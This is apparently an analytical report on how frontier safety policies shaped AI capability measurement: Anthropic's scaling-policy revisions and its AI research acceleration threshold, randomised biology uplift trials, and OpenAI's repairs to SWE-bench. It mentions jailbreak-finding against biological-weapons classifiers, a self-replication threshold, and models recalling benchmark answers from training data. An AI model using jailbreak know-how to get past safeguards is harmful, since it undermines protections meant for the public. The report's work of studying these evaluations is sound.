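| 3.0 | February 2026 | A complete rewrite, with regular risk reports and no general promise to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | A clearer definition of the AI research threshold |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | A revised threshold for new kinds of weapon |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Another revision of the AI research threshold |

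The October 2024 changes are the most informative about measurement. Anthropic gave up preset tests because its most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve them in advance, and because a fixed list might miss new risks. It dropped the buffer because the science was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. It also demoted one threshold, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, to a checkpoint that prompts further testing. Anthropic admitted that it had set this threshold before it had a clear threat model, partly to have one in place while it developed a better sense of the threats.

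Anthropic also published a list of ways it had fallen short of its own policy in the first year. Some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, and the company said it was now tracking such gaps systematically. This roughly fits the mechanism in Karnofsky's primer, but the gain was small. Researchers had been prompting models to reason step by step since 2022, so the policy led Anthropic to catch up with known practice but produced no new technique.

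In another respect the policy made testing worse, because its three-month deadline led teams to run tests often instead of improving them. One round finished three days late, which put the company in breach, because staff were refining their elicitation, which improved the results. In one domain, nobody knew how to design tests around the sixfold buffer, so staff relied on observation and rough predictions.

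### Safeguards improved more than measurement

On 24 February 2026, along with version 3.0, Anthropic published an assessment of how the policy had worked. Karnofsky published a longer, more personal one the same day. The two assessments agree on most points, and both are much more positive about safeguards than about tests.

Anthropic hoped the policy would act as "an internal forcing function" by making safeguards a condition of launching a model, and it thinks this worked. It built increasingly accurate classifiers to meet its own standard for chemical and biological risks, and switched them on in May 2025. Some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers.

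Karnofsky makes a stronger causal claim: he believes that Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) in these areas without something very like the policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of it. The policy also got people across the company to cooperate, from engineers running the production systems to staff hearing from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. He is more doubtful about the policy's effect on security, because it concentrated work on preventing model theft and may have drawn attention away from duller, more general improvements.

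The safeguards have had failures too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name, highlights Anthropic's disclosure that it had not noticed a gap in the classifiers for eleven months. Anthropic found and disclosed the gap itself, which is some evidence that having to report on a safeguard makes a company check it.

Testing of the safeguards has also improved. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, with an automated system. It compared the system's findings with those of bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic assessed its own result, but the question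 has a fairly clear answer, since a jailbreak either gets past the classifier or it doesn't.

Whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is much harder to establish. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, for example. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long trial with novices in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models had come out by the time the trial ended.

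Anthropic switched on its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky now thinks he was mistaken to imagine a single threshold that a model would cross early enough for companies to avoid serious risk, but late enough for the crossing to persuade governments to act.

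The thresholds therefore defined the question Anthropic needed to answer, but after two and a half years it still could not answer it. A defender of the bet can reply that this is a short time for a new science, and that Karnofsky argued in 2024 that companies would learn by discovering where their commitments failed. That reply is fair, but if better tests confirm the bet and failed tests count as learning, it is hard to see what result would count against it. The evidence up to February 2026 shows clearer goals and better habits in capability measurement, but little else.

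### The pressure to find nothing

Karnofsky also complains, more seriously, that the policy had begun to distort Anthropic's judgement. The next thresholds implied a need to defend models against government-backed attackers. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that calls the highest level of such security "currently not possible". Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time without a pause that might last years, or security so tight that it would amount to a pause.

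Declaring a threshold crossed would therefore have greatly damaged the company, and he thought it would have brought little visible public benefit. He describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track, but he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. He concludes that a target motivates people when it is both ambitious and achievable, as resistance to jailbreaks turned out to be. The later goals were based on what would make the risk low, without considering whether anyone could achieve them.

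This testimony needs some discounting because Karnofsky had been pushing for the revision for about a year, and the pressure he describes is one of the best arguments for it. But he was in a position to know, and companies do not usually volunteer that their safety assessments were under strain. His account also fits Esposito and Zhang's theoretical warning about high stakes.

Anthropic's decisions fit the complaint, though there are few of them. In May 2025, when the safeguards were nearly ready and the cost was reasonable, Anthropic was unsure and chose caution. In early February 2026, it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate the work of a junior AI researcher, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

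METR (2026) later reviewed a related section of Anthropic's first risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with this conclusion, but only because of other evidence, and found that the report did not adequately support it. The report relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff that had a small sample and coarse answer options, and the company had counted one missing answer as a no. That could easily have been an accident, but somebody who badly wanted a different answer would have been more likely to catch it.

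The problem stems from who runs the tests as well as from the high stakes. NIST's face recognition tests affected what the government would buy, but NIST had no product among those tested. Anthropic ran its own tests and would have borne the burden of a positive result. It chose to relieve this pressure by lowering the stakes. It could also hand the judgement to somebody else, but has only partly done so. Its current policy requires an outside review when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk.

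### The critics of version 3.0

Under the new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It justifies this as a response to a collective action problem, in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one developer paused and others did not. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case and Anthropic has yet to match them.

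In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new document's fundamental design principle. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that METR's original proposal included an escape clause for a developer whose careless rivals pressed ahead. He accepts that many people understood the policy as a binding promise to pause and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, but he says a voluntary pause by one company was never a main purpose of the policy.

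Another objection is that a company has little reason to make commitments it can later rewrite. Karnofsky answers that this rewrite took a year of hard work, so the old text was not easy to change. A further objection is that a company could publish an empty risk report. He concedes that very little in the policy itself prevents this. He is relying on employees who believe in the exercise and on outsiders who compare different companies' reports.

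These are reasonable answers about risk, but they leave a problem for evaluation methods. The mechanism in Karnofsky's primer works because somebody needs the result. When crossing a threshold has milder consequences, a company has less reason to hide a crossing, but also less reason to pay for a precise measurement. The months after the revision provide early evidence of which effect is stronger.

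### The AI research threshold in 2026

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated research more often than any other. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also cross it through "dramatic acceleration", which means it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the previous rate. The previous rate is the fastest that Anthropic sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research. If a normal year's progress triples both computing power and algorithmic efficiency, effective compute grows by a factor of $3 \times 3 = 9$. Doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, for a factor of $9^2 = 81$. For the acceleration to count, automation must plausibly explain much of the doubling, and further acceleration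 must seem likely.

In July Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One question was whether the threshold would be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged. The company decided that it would not. By August its best task-based tests of research ability had also saturated, which left the overall pace of progress as the main thing to measure.

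In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated that AI had not yet doubled the company's rate of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was a factor of just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's own figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been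 crossed by then.

METR also spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and found that the company's models had been improving since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. Brinsa reports a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. METR's baseline period also differs from the one in Anthropic's policy. With this much uncertainty, the estimate cannot establish whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold of exactly two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the published findings as showing that it had. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the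 unredacted report.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its IPO prospectus that it had met the threshold. As quoted by Zinner, it based this on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

This episode partly supports both accounts. The question came from a safety policy, and without that policy Anthropic would have had little reason to let outsiders study the progress of its unreleased models. Nobody paid METR for the work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR lives on donations and takes no fees from the companies. But the instrument METR used came from research. It was an index built from ordinary benchmarks,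 most of which people had created to compare models.

Anthropic declared its most demanding threshold met less than nine months after it removed its general promise to pause. This timing fits the distortion argument, since it is what one would expect if the old consequences had discouraged such findings. Large improvements in Anthropic's models over that period could also explain the timing. The law may have influenced the announcement as much as the new policy did, because investors can bring legal claims against a company over a misleading prospectus. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders are poorly placed to judge between these explanations.

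Anthropic still held models back under the looser policy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October that it had held back its Mythos model for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). On 30 November he announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). That reason is much broader than a test result, and nobody could have predicted from the policy's thresholds when such a pause would come.

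## Randomised trials of whether AI helps novices in biology

Anthropic's threshold for known biological weapons depends on how much a model would help someone with basic scientific training. The most direct way to measure this is to randomly assign people with that training to work with or without a model, then compare how they do. AI companies and biosecurity researchers have run several such trials since 2023. Doctors had already relied on randomised trials for decades, and economists were using them to study AI at work.

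### How a trial measures uplift

The organisers randomly assign half of the participants to use an AI system and the internet, and the other half, the control group, to use only the internet. Everyone attempts the same tasks, and the scorers do not know who had the AI. Random assignment should make the two groups about equally talented and experienced, so a large gap in their scores, which researchers call uplift, probably comes from the AI. The control group has the internet because much of the relevant information is already public, and the trial is meant to measure only what the AI adds.

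Uplift can be a difference in average scores or, when people simply succeed or fail, a ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{share of the AI group that succeeds}}{\text{share of the control group that succeeds}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled the success rate. With small groups, the ratio can be high or low by luck, so careful researchers also report an interval, the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

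### Why question-and-answer tests stopped being enough

Written tests are much cheaper to repeat than trials, and for a while they were good enough, because a model that knew less than experts was unlikely to raise a novice to their level. Luca Righetti, who worked on the largest of the trials, explains in a post for METR (2026) that this argument failed in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A high score left it unclear whether a model would help novices, who would still have to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and carry out the instructions by hand.

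*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, looked at the first two of these difficulties. It gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The assignment was not fully random, since ten participants alternated between having AI and not having it. The models often scored higher on their own than novices did with their help, so a test of the model alone would have overstated what these people could do with it, even on tasks done at a computer.

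### Two trials from early 2024

RAND ran one of the first trials. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, describe 12 main teams of three researchers, who played the part of attackers in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model. They spent up to seven weeks writing a plan, and eight experts then scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility, $b$, and operational feasibility, $o$. RAND combined the two as

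$$v = \sqrt{b \times o}$$

One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations. The formula gives a combined score of 2.37, lower than the ordinary average of 2.88, because a plan whose biology fails won't work even if its logistics are good.

Plans written with a model scored on average 0.22 points lower than plans written without one, a difference consistent with chance (p = 0.64). The trial had so few teams that it could have detected only a large effect. RAND found that a team's make-up seemed to matter more than access to a model. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, so the results partly reflect its refusals.

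RAND paid for the work with its own income and gifts from its supporters, and AI companies provided secure access to the models. Mouton and colleagues wanted to inform policy and regulation. They cite President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which they say required developers to test whether their systems could help make biological or nuclear weapons. The order probably did not prompt the trial, because the models dated from that summer. In August, RAND's president had published a proposal for regulating powerful models, and Mouton and colleagues thank him for stressing the research's importance. Both concern about the risk and anticipation of regulation seem to have motivated the trial.

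OpenAI's trial has a closer connection to a safety policy, since *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) presents it as early work under the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI ran the trial with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy that wrote the tasks and marked the answers. OpenAI names no outside funder. The trial recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university course in biology. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made, though the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without that correction.

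OpenAI used people instead of an automated test because a person can adapt a question, correct the model's mistakes and follow up. It also gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, and suggested that this might partly explain why its conclusion differed from RAND's.

The safety policy affected how OpenAI thought about statistics. The company wanted a "tripwire" that would signal the need for caution. Standard methods mainly guard against reporting an effect that doesn't exist, but missing a real effect may be much worse for a tripwire. OpenAI also admitted that it did not know how large an increase would be dangerous. Someone deciding whether to add safeguards would have to settle which error matters more and how large an increase is dangerous, while an academic could publish the result without settling either.

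Even so, OpenAI published its framework only in December 2023, and the trial's results appeared on 31 January. Vetting, testing and marking 100 people almost certainly took longer than that, so the policy and the trial probably developed together. The two trials were also not independent of each other, because Gryphon Scientific also helped to design and run RAND's exercise and supplied 18 of its 45 participants. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both trials had such serious limitations that their main value was in shaping later research.

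### Eight weeks in a real laboratory

Both of those trials tested only written answers. In summer 2025, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks on harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77 of them could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while 76 had only the internet. Neither group had human guidance. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups so that the scorers could not tell whose they were.

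The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group managed it (5.2%), against five in the control group (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the nonprofit, gives these success rates:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
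| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The interval includes both a large reduction in success and more than a doubling, so the result does not show that AI failed to help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Still, these results are far below the fourfold gain on computer-based problems. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people with AI came to find AI less useful as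 the weeks went by.

The Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies set up to work on safety, funded the trial along with the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Hong and colleagues consulted the funders on the design but kept control of it. Staff from six AI companies, including the three whose models participants used, also helped with design and operations. The stated reason for the trial was that existing tests could not show how novices use models over long periods or whether they can turn advice into practical work. Righetti writes more directly that the goal was to inform AI policy.

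### Trials that no safety rule required

Little of the design itself came from AI governance. Hong and colleagues followed CONSORT, a reporting standard for medical trials, and took their definition of the effect they were measuring from guidance for drug trials. Both required them to decide matters such as how to count people who dropped out, and they counted them as failures. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also draws on medical standards.

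AI did create new problems for control groups. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that people in the control group can use a commercial chatbot at home, whereas patients in a drug trial usually cannot get the drug elsewhere. Search engines are also adding AI answers, which makes it harder to give the control group internet access without AI. The laboratory trial blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and network. Four people still reported occasional use, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

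Trials of AI at work came before those in biology and were run for economic reasons. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (February 2023) describes an experiment in which programmers wrote a small web server as fast as they could, some of them with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. The stated motive was that productivity gains from AI could affect jobs, skills and the organisation of firms. The paper appeared seven months before the first frontier safety policy, and nobody needed its result to decide whether a model was safe.

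METR's trial with software developers is a closer comparison in method, though METR does have a stake in AI risk. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, noted that the Copilot programmers, who finished 56% faster with AI, had worked on an artificial task. They asked 16 experienced developers to list real work that their own projects needed, 246 tasks in all, and then decided at random for each task whether the developer could use AI. They measured

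$$S = \frac{\text{expected time with AI allowed}}{\text{expected time with AI disallowed}} - 1$$

The developers had predicted that AI would reduce the time they spent on tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. The trial measured a 19% increase. No safety rule required this trial either, and its result surprised METR much as the laboratory trial later surprised biosecurity experts.

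METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. More developers than in the first trial declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose AI would halve the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and make no difference to the rest. If the developer submits only the tasks that AI would not speed up, the trial will show no effect.

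The second trial estimated that AI reduced the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR (2026) called these results an unreliable signal and thought the true speed-up was probably larger. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. One returning developer wanted to help but said, "I really like using AI!" METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and tasks that the researchers choose.

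The biology trial avoided part of this problem because the organisers chose the tasks and assigned each person to one group for all eight weeks. But it excluded anyone who refused random assignment. If people who rely on AI start to refuse, a future trial will miss the novices who are best at using it.

### When stronger models arrive first

Anthropic objects that a long laboratory trial measures models that newer ones have already overtaken. This is true of the 2025 trial. Four leading models came out while it was running. Participants could use new releases from the three companies, but GPT-5 arrived only on day 28 of 39. The trial ended in August, and the paper did not appear until the following February.

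METR published Righetti's reply to the timing problem five days before Anthropic raised the problem in its policy announcement. He accepts that a trial for every release is infeasible. He proposes running one about every six months to check whether the quick tests still predict what people can do, and using the quick tests on each new model in between. If evidence were needed continuously, a single trial could keep recruiting as new models came out. He limits the proposal to releases a company can partly reverse, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model it hosts itself.

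The proposal is sensible, but a single trial cannot establish how test scores relate to success in the laboratory, and that relationship may change as models improve. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) offers a cheaper way to update an old result. SecureBio and RAND analysed the transcripts from the 2025 trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice, while the models of 2026 were more accurate. A lack of practical skill was therefore not the only thing holding the novices back. The trial's result probably understates the help newer models could give them, though only another trial can show by how much.

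### What governance may have supplied

Governance demand helped make the question precise, but researchers had already raised it. Hong and colleagues cite a paper from June 2023, three months before Anthropic's first policy, on whether language models could widen access to dangerous biotechnology. Concern about the risk was evidently enough to start the research. But product teams and labour economists had no reason to test whether beginners could complete the steps of building a virus, and all of these trials came from people with an interest in biological risk.

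The influence on what the trials measured is clearer, and it had a drawback. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a small pilot, argues that the definition of uplift should follow from an explicit threat model. The 2025 trial's main outcome does this by requiring participants to pass all three core tasks, since someone who fails any one of them cannot build the virus. But so few people passed all three that the outcome revealed little. The step-by-step measures were more informative about how AI helped. This supports the pilot's other recommendation, that studies which cannot yet settle go/no-go decisions should try to explain how AI changes what people do instead of testing for a single yes or no.

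The decision that a trial is meant to inform can also change its comparison group. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small written trial that the AI developer ran before releasing Beam. Reflection wanted to know how much risk the release would add, which an ordinary internet control group would not have shown, so it compared novices using Beam with novices using Kimi K3, an existing model. The Beam group did worse.

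Interpreting a trial also requires judging what a given amount of uplift would mean, a problem OpenAI left open in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* made a start on it. Its forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. That estimate is only a judgement, but policymakers can compare trial results with it. The forecasters' estimates of biological risk also converged after they saw the 2025 result and one another's forecasts.

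The laboratory trial's funding is weaker evidence for the governance account. The companies' forum helped pay for the trial, but so did two philanthropic funders. The total was $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million that Righetti gives as the cost of one well-known set of written biology questions. He thinks the trial should have happened earlier and that the main obstacle was finding people who could run it. Four such people worked on it for more than a year.

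Outside researchers would have found access to models the hardest of the developers' contributions to replace. OpenAI supplied a version of GPT-4 without refusals, Reflection tested a version of Beam before its launch, and the laboratory trial used models without their safety classifiers. RAND also had secure access, but one of the models it used refused to answer. Philanthropists could have paid for more participants, but only the developers could provide unfiltered versions of their closed models, and a safety policy gave them a reason to do so.

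## SWE-bench: an academic coding test repaired for a safety policy

Trials with human participants take months, so developers also need tests that they can run quickly on every new model. In 2024 OpenAI repaired one such test, SWE-bench, for use under its safety policy. SWE-bench came from academia and tests whether AI can fix faults in real software. AI companies then routinely reported scores on the repaired version in their product announcements. In 2026 OpenAI abandoned it for a commercial successor, and withdrew support for that one less than five months later. OpenAI published its reasons and its counts each time, which makes this a good case for studying why a company repairs a test.

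### How the test works

Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released SWE-bench in October 2023. Its problems come from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. A user who finds a fault in a program, or wants a new feature, posts a description called an issue. A programmer then proposes a change, called a pull request, often with tests, which are short programs that check whether the change works. If the project's maintainers approve the change, they merge it into the main code.

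To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and dropped any problem where no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 problems.

A model receives the issue and the old code, and writes a patch, a file listing changes to the code. It never sees the tests. To solve the problem, the patch must make the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before. The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

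Jimenez and colleagues created SWE-bench for ordinary research reasons. They thought models had outpaced the available tests, most of which posed self-contained puzzles that a few lines of code could solve. They wanted a harder, more realistic test that would help people develop better models. The US National Science Foundation and the software company Oracle supported the work. Anthropic had published the first frontier safety policy only a month before SWE-bench appeared.

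The SWE-bench paper also anticipated several problems that others later documented. A hidden test might call a new function by a name the original programmer had made up, so the researchers tried to filter out such tasks. The paper warned that code that passes its tests can still be less thorough and less readable than human work. It suggested countering contamination by adding tasks that appeared on GitHub after a model's training.

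### The repair of 2024

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) begins with the company's Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI tracked how well its models could act on their own. The ability to complete software work unaided was a key part of the framework's medium risk level for autonomy. OpenAI's staff had noticed that some SWE-bench problems were hard or impossible for reasons unrelated to programming skill, so the test understated what models could do. Understating a model's abilities is more dangerous than overstating them when the result informs a safety decision.

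One of these problems comes from scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library. A user noticed that one of its functions accepted an option called "copy" but ignored it, and asked whether they had missed something. A model could reasonably make the option work or remove it. But to pass the hidden test, it had to add a warning that "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22", along with a sentence about when support would end. The wording had to match exactly, and the programmers had settled on it in a discussion the model could not read, so a model that fully understood the fault could still fail.

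OpenAI recruited 93 developers who knew Python and had passed a trial round. They reviewed 1,699 problems drawn at random from the original set, with three developers labelling each problem independently. They rated, on a scale from 0 to 3, how badly the issue left out necessary information and how far the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a problem if any of the three gave it a 2 or higher on either question. This strict rule could remove many good problems. If each developer wrongly rated a good problem 2 or higher one time in ten, only 73% of good problems would survive all three reviews ($0.9^3 \approx 0.73$).

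The developers found serious gaps in the description of 38.3% of the problems and unfair tests in 61.1%. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the problems, which left about 540, and published 500 of those as SWE-bench Verified. Its model GPT-4o scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the new one.

The discarded problems cannot all have been impossible, or the score would have risen further. If the 500 are typical of the problems that survived, GPT-4o's success rate $x$ on the discarded ones should roughly satisfy

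$$0.16 = (0.317 \times 0.332) + (0.683 \times x)$$

which gives an $x$ of about 8%. OpenAI itself said that the filter was probably overzealous. It also considered whether the score had risen only because the surviving problems were easier. When it compared problems of similar difficulty, scores had still gone up, most clearly among the easier ones.

The repair dealt mainly with errors that made scores too low. The developers did not rate whether a test might accept a bad solution, though they could mention it in a free-text comment. OpenAI conceded that models had probably seen many of the problems in training, since all of them came from public code, but it did nothing about this. It also admitted that the benchmark covered only a narrow part of what the company meant by autonomy.

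### Parallel work in Illinois

A team at the University of Illinois found many of the same flaws at about the same time. In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) wanted to show that a simple program built around a language model could fix code about as well as complicated AI agents. To compare the programs fairly, they went through all 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, the Princeton group's smaller and easier set. In 10% of them, the issue left out something essential, such as the exact text of an error message or the name of a new function. Another 5% contained misleading suggestions, and 4.3% contained the exact fix. They removed these problems and published results on the remaining 249.

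OpenAI cites this paper as concurrent work, while Xia and colleagues describe OpenAI's version as later work that confirmed their approach. The two projects had some contact by the end, because OpenAI used the Illinois program to get GPT-4o's score of 33.2%. OpenAI also thanks Tao Lin for first pointing out many of the flaws. Discovering them clearly did not require a safety policy.

The Illinois team also removed problems that gave the answer away, which OpenAI's two ratings did not cover. A researcher comparing programs has reason to remove unfair help as well as unfair obstacles. (Whether a suggested fix is unfair help is debatable, since real bug reports often contain one.)

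The academics lacked the scale to do this review, and OpenAI paid for it. The review required three labels on each of 1,699 problems, or about 5,100 reviews in total, and each reviewer first had to understand an unfamiliar codebase. In Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Mia Glaese of OpenAI says it is hard to overstate how much effort this took.

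### A standard figure in product launches

SWE-bench Verified was soon used beyond its original purpose, becoming, by OpenAI's account, a standard metric in announcements of new models. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI regularly cited their scores to show progress. Buyers looked at the same scores, according to Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), which argues that companies should not rely on a leaderboard unless its owners publish audits of the test. Glaese attributes the popularity of such tests partly to convenience, because anyone can run them without human help and compare the results across the industry.

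In June 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published an outside check of the test. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems could solve, and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole set was flawed, which they considered fairly low. They were more worried about contamination, because the problems were public and half dated from 2020 or earlier.

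They also asked what the test measured. About 90% of the problems would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and nearly half came from a single project, the web framework Django. A high score showed that a model could make small, well-described repairs to familiar code. This narrow scope was a serious limitation for anyone who wanted to know whether a model could work alone for days, though it mattered little to a company comparing its new model with its old one.

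### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 the best scores had almost stopped rising. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that they rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaws they reported.

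At least 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required solution details that the issue didn't specify. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features, often because the original programmer had fixed several issues at once and the model had received only one of them. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI picked because a strong model struggled with them. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set, still well above Epoch's estimate. If no model could fairly pass those 82, the highest score a model could fairly get would be 83.6%, and the leading models were already close to that.

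One flawed problem came from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The problem's tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", but the issue did not give that name, so any solution that used a different one failed. The Princeton group had meant to exclude this kind of problem in 2023, and OpenAI's reviewers had approved this one in 2024.

Contamination had meanwhile raised scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the issue did not specify. The model's written reasoning contained information about the parameter from a later version of Django. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points of its score, slightly more than the best score had risen in the preceding six months.

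OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some problems. For example, Gemini reproduced a one-character change to a username rule when given little more than an identification number. OpenAI published examples without saying how common they were, so the number of points contamination added to each company's score is unclear. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro.

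### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI, the data supplier that also worked on the computer-based biology study, had released Pro in September 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) write in *SWE-Bench Pro* that they built it because existing tests suffered from contamination and included trivial problems. In Verified, 161 of the 500 problems needed changes to only one or two lines. They collected 1,865 harder problems and divided them into three sets.

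| Set | Problems | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Open to everyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Private, for later checks |
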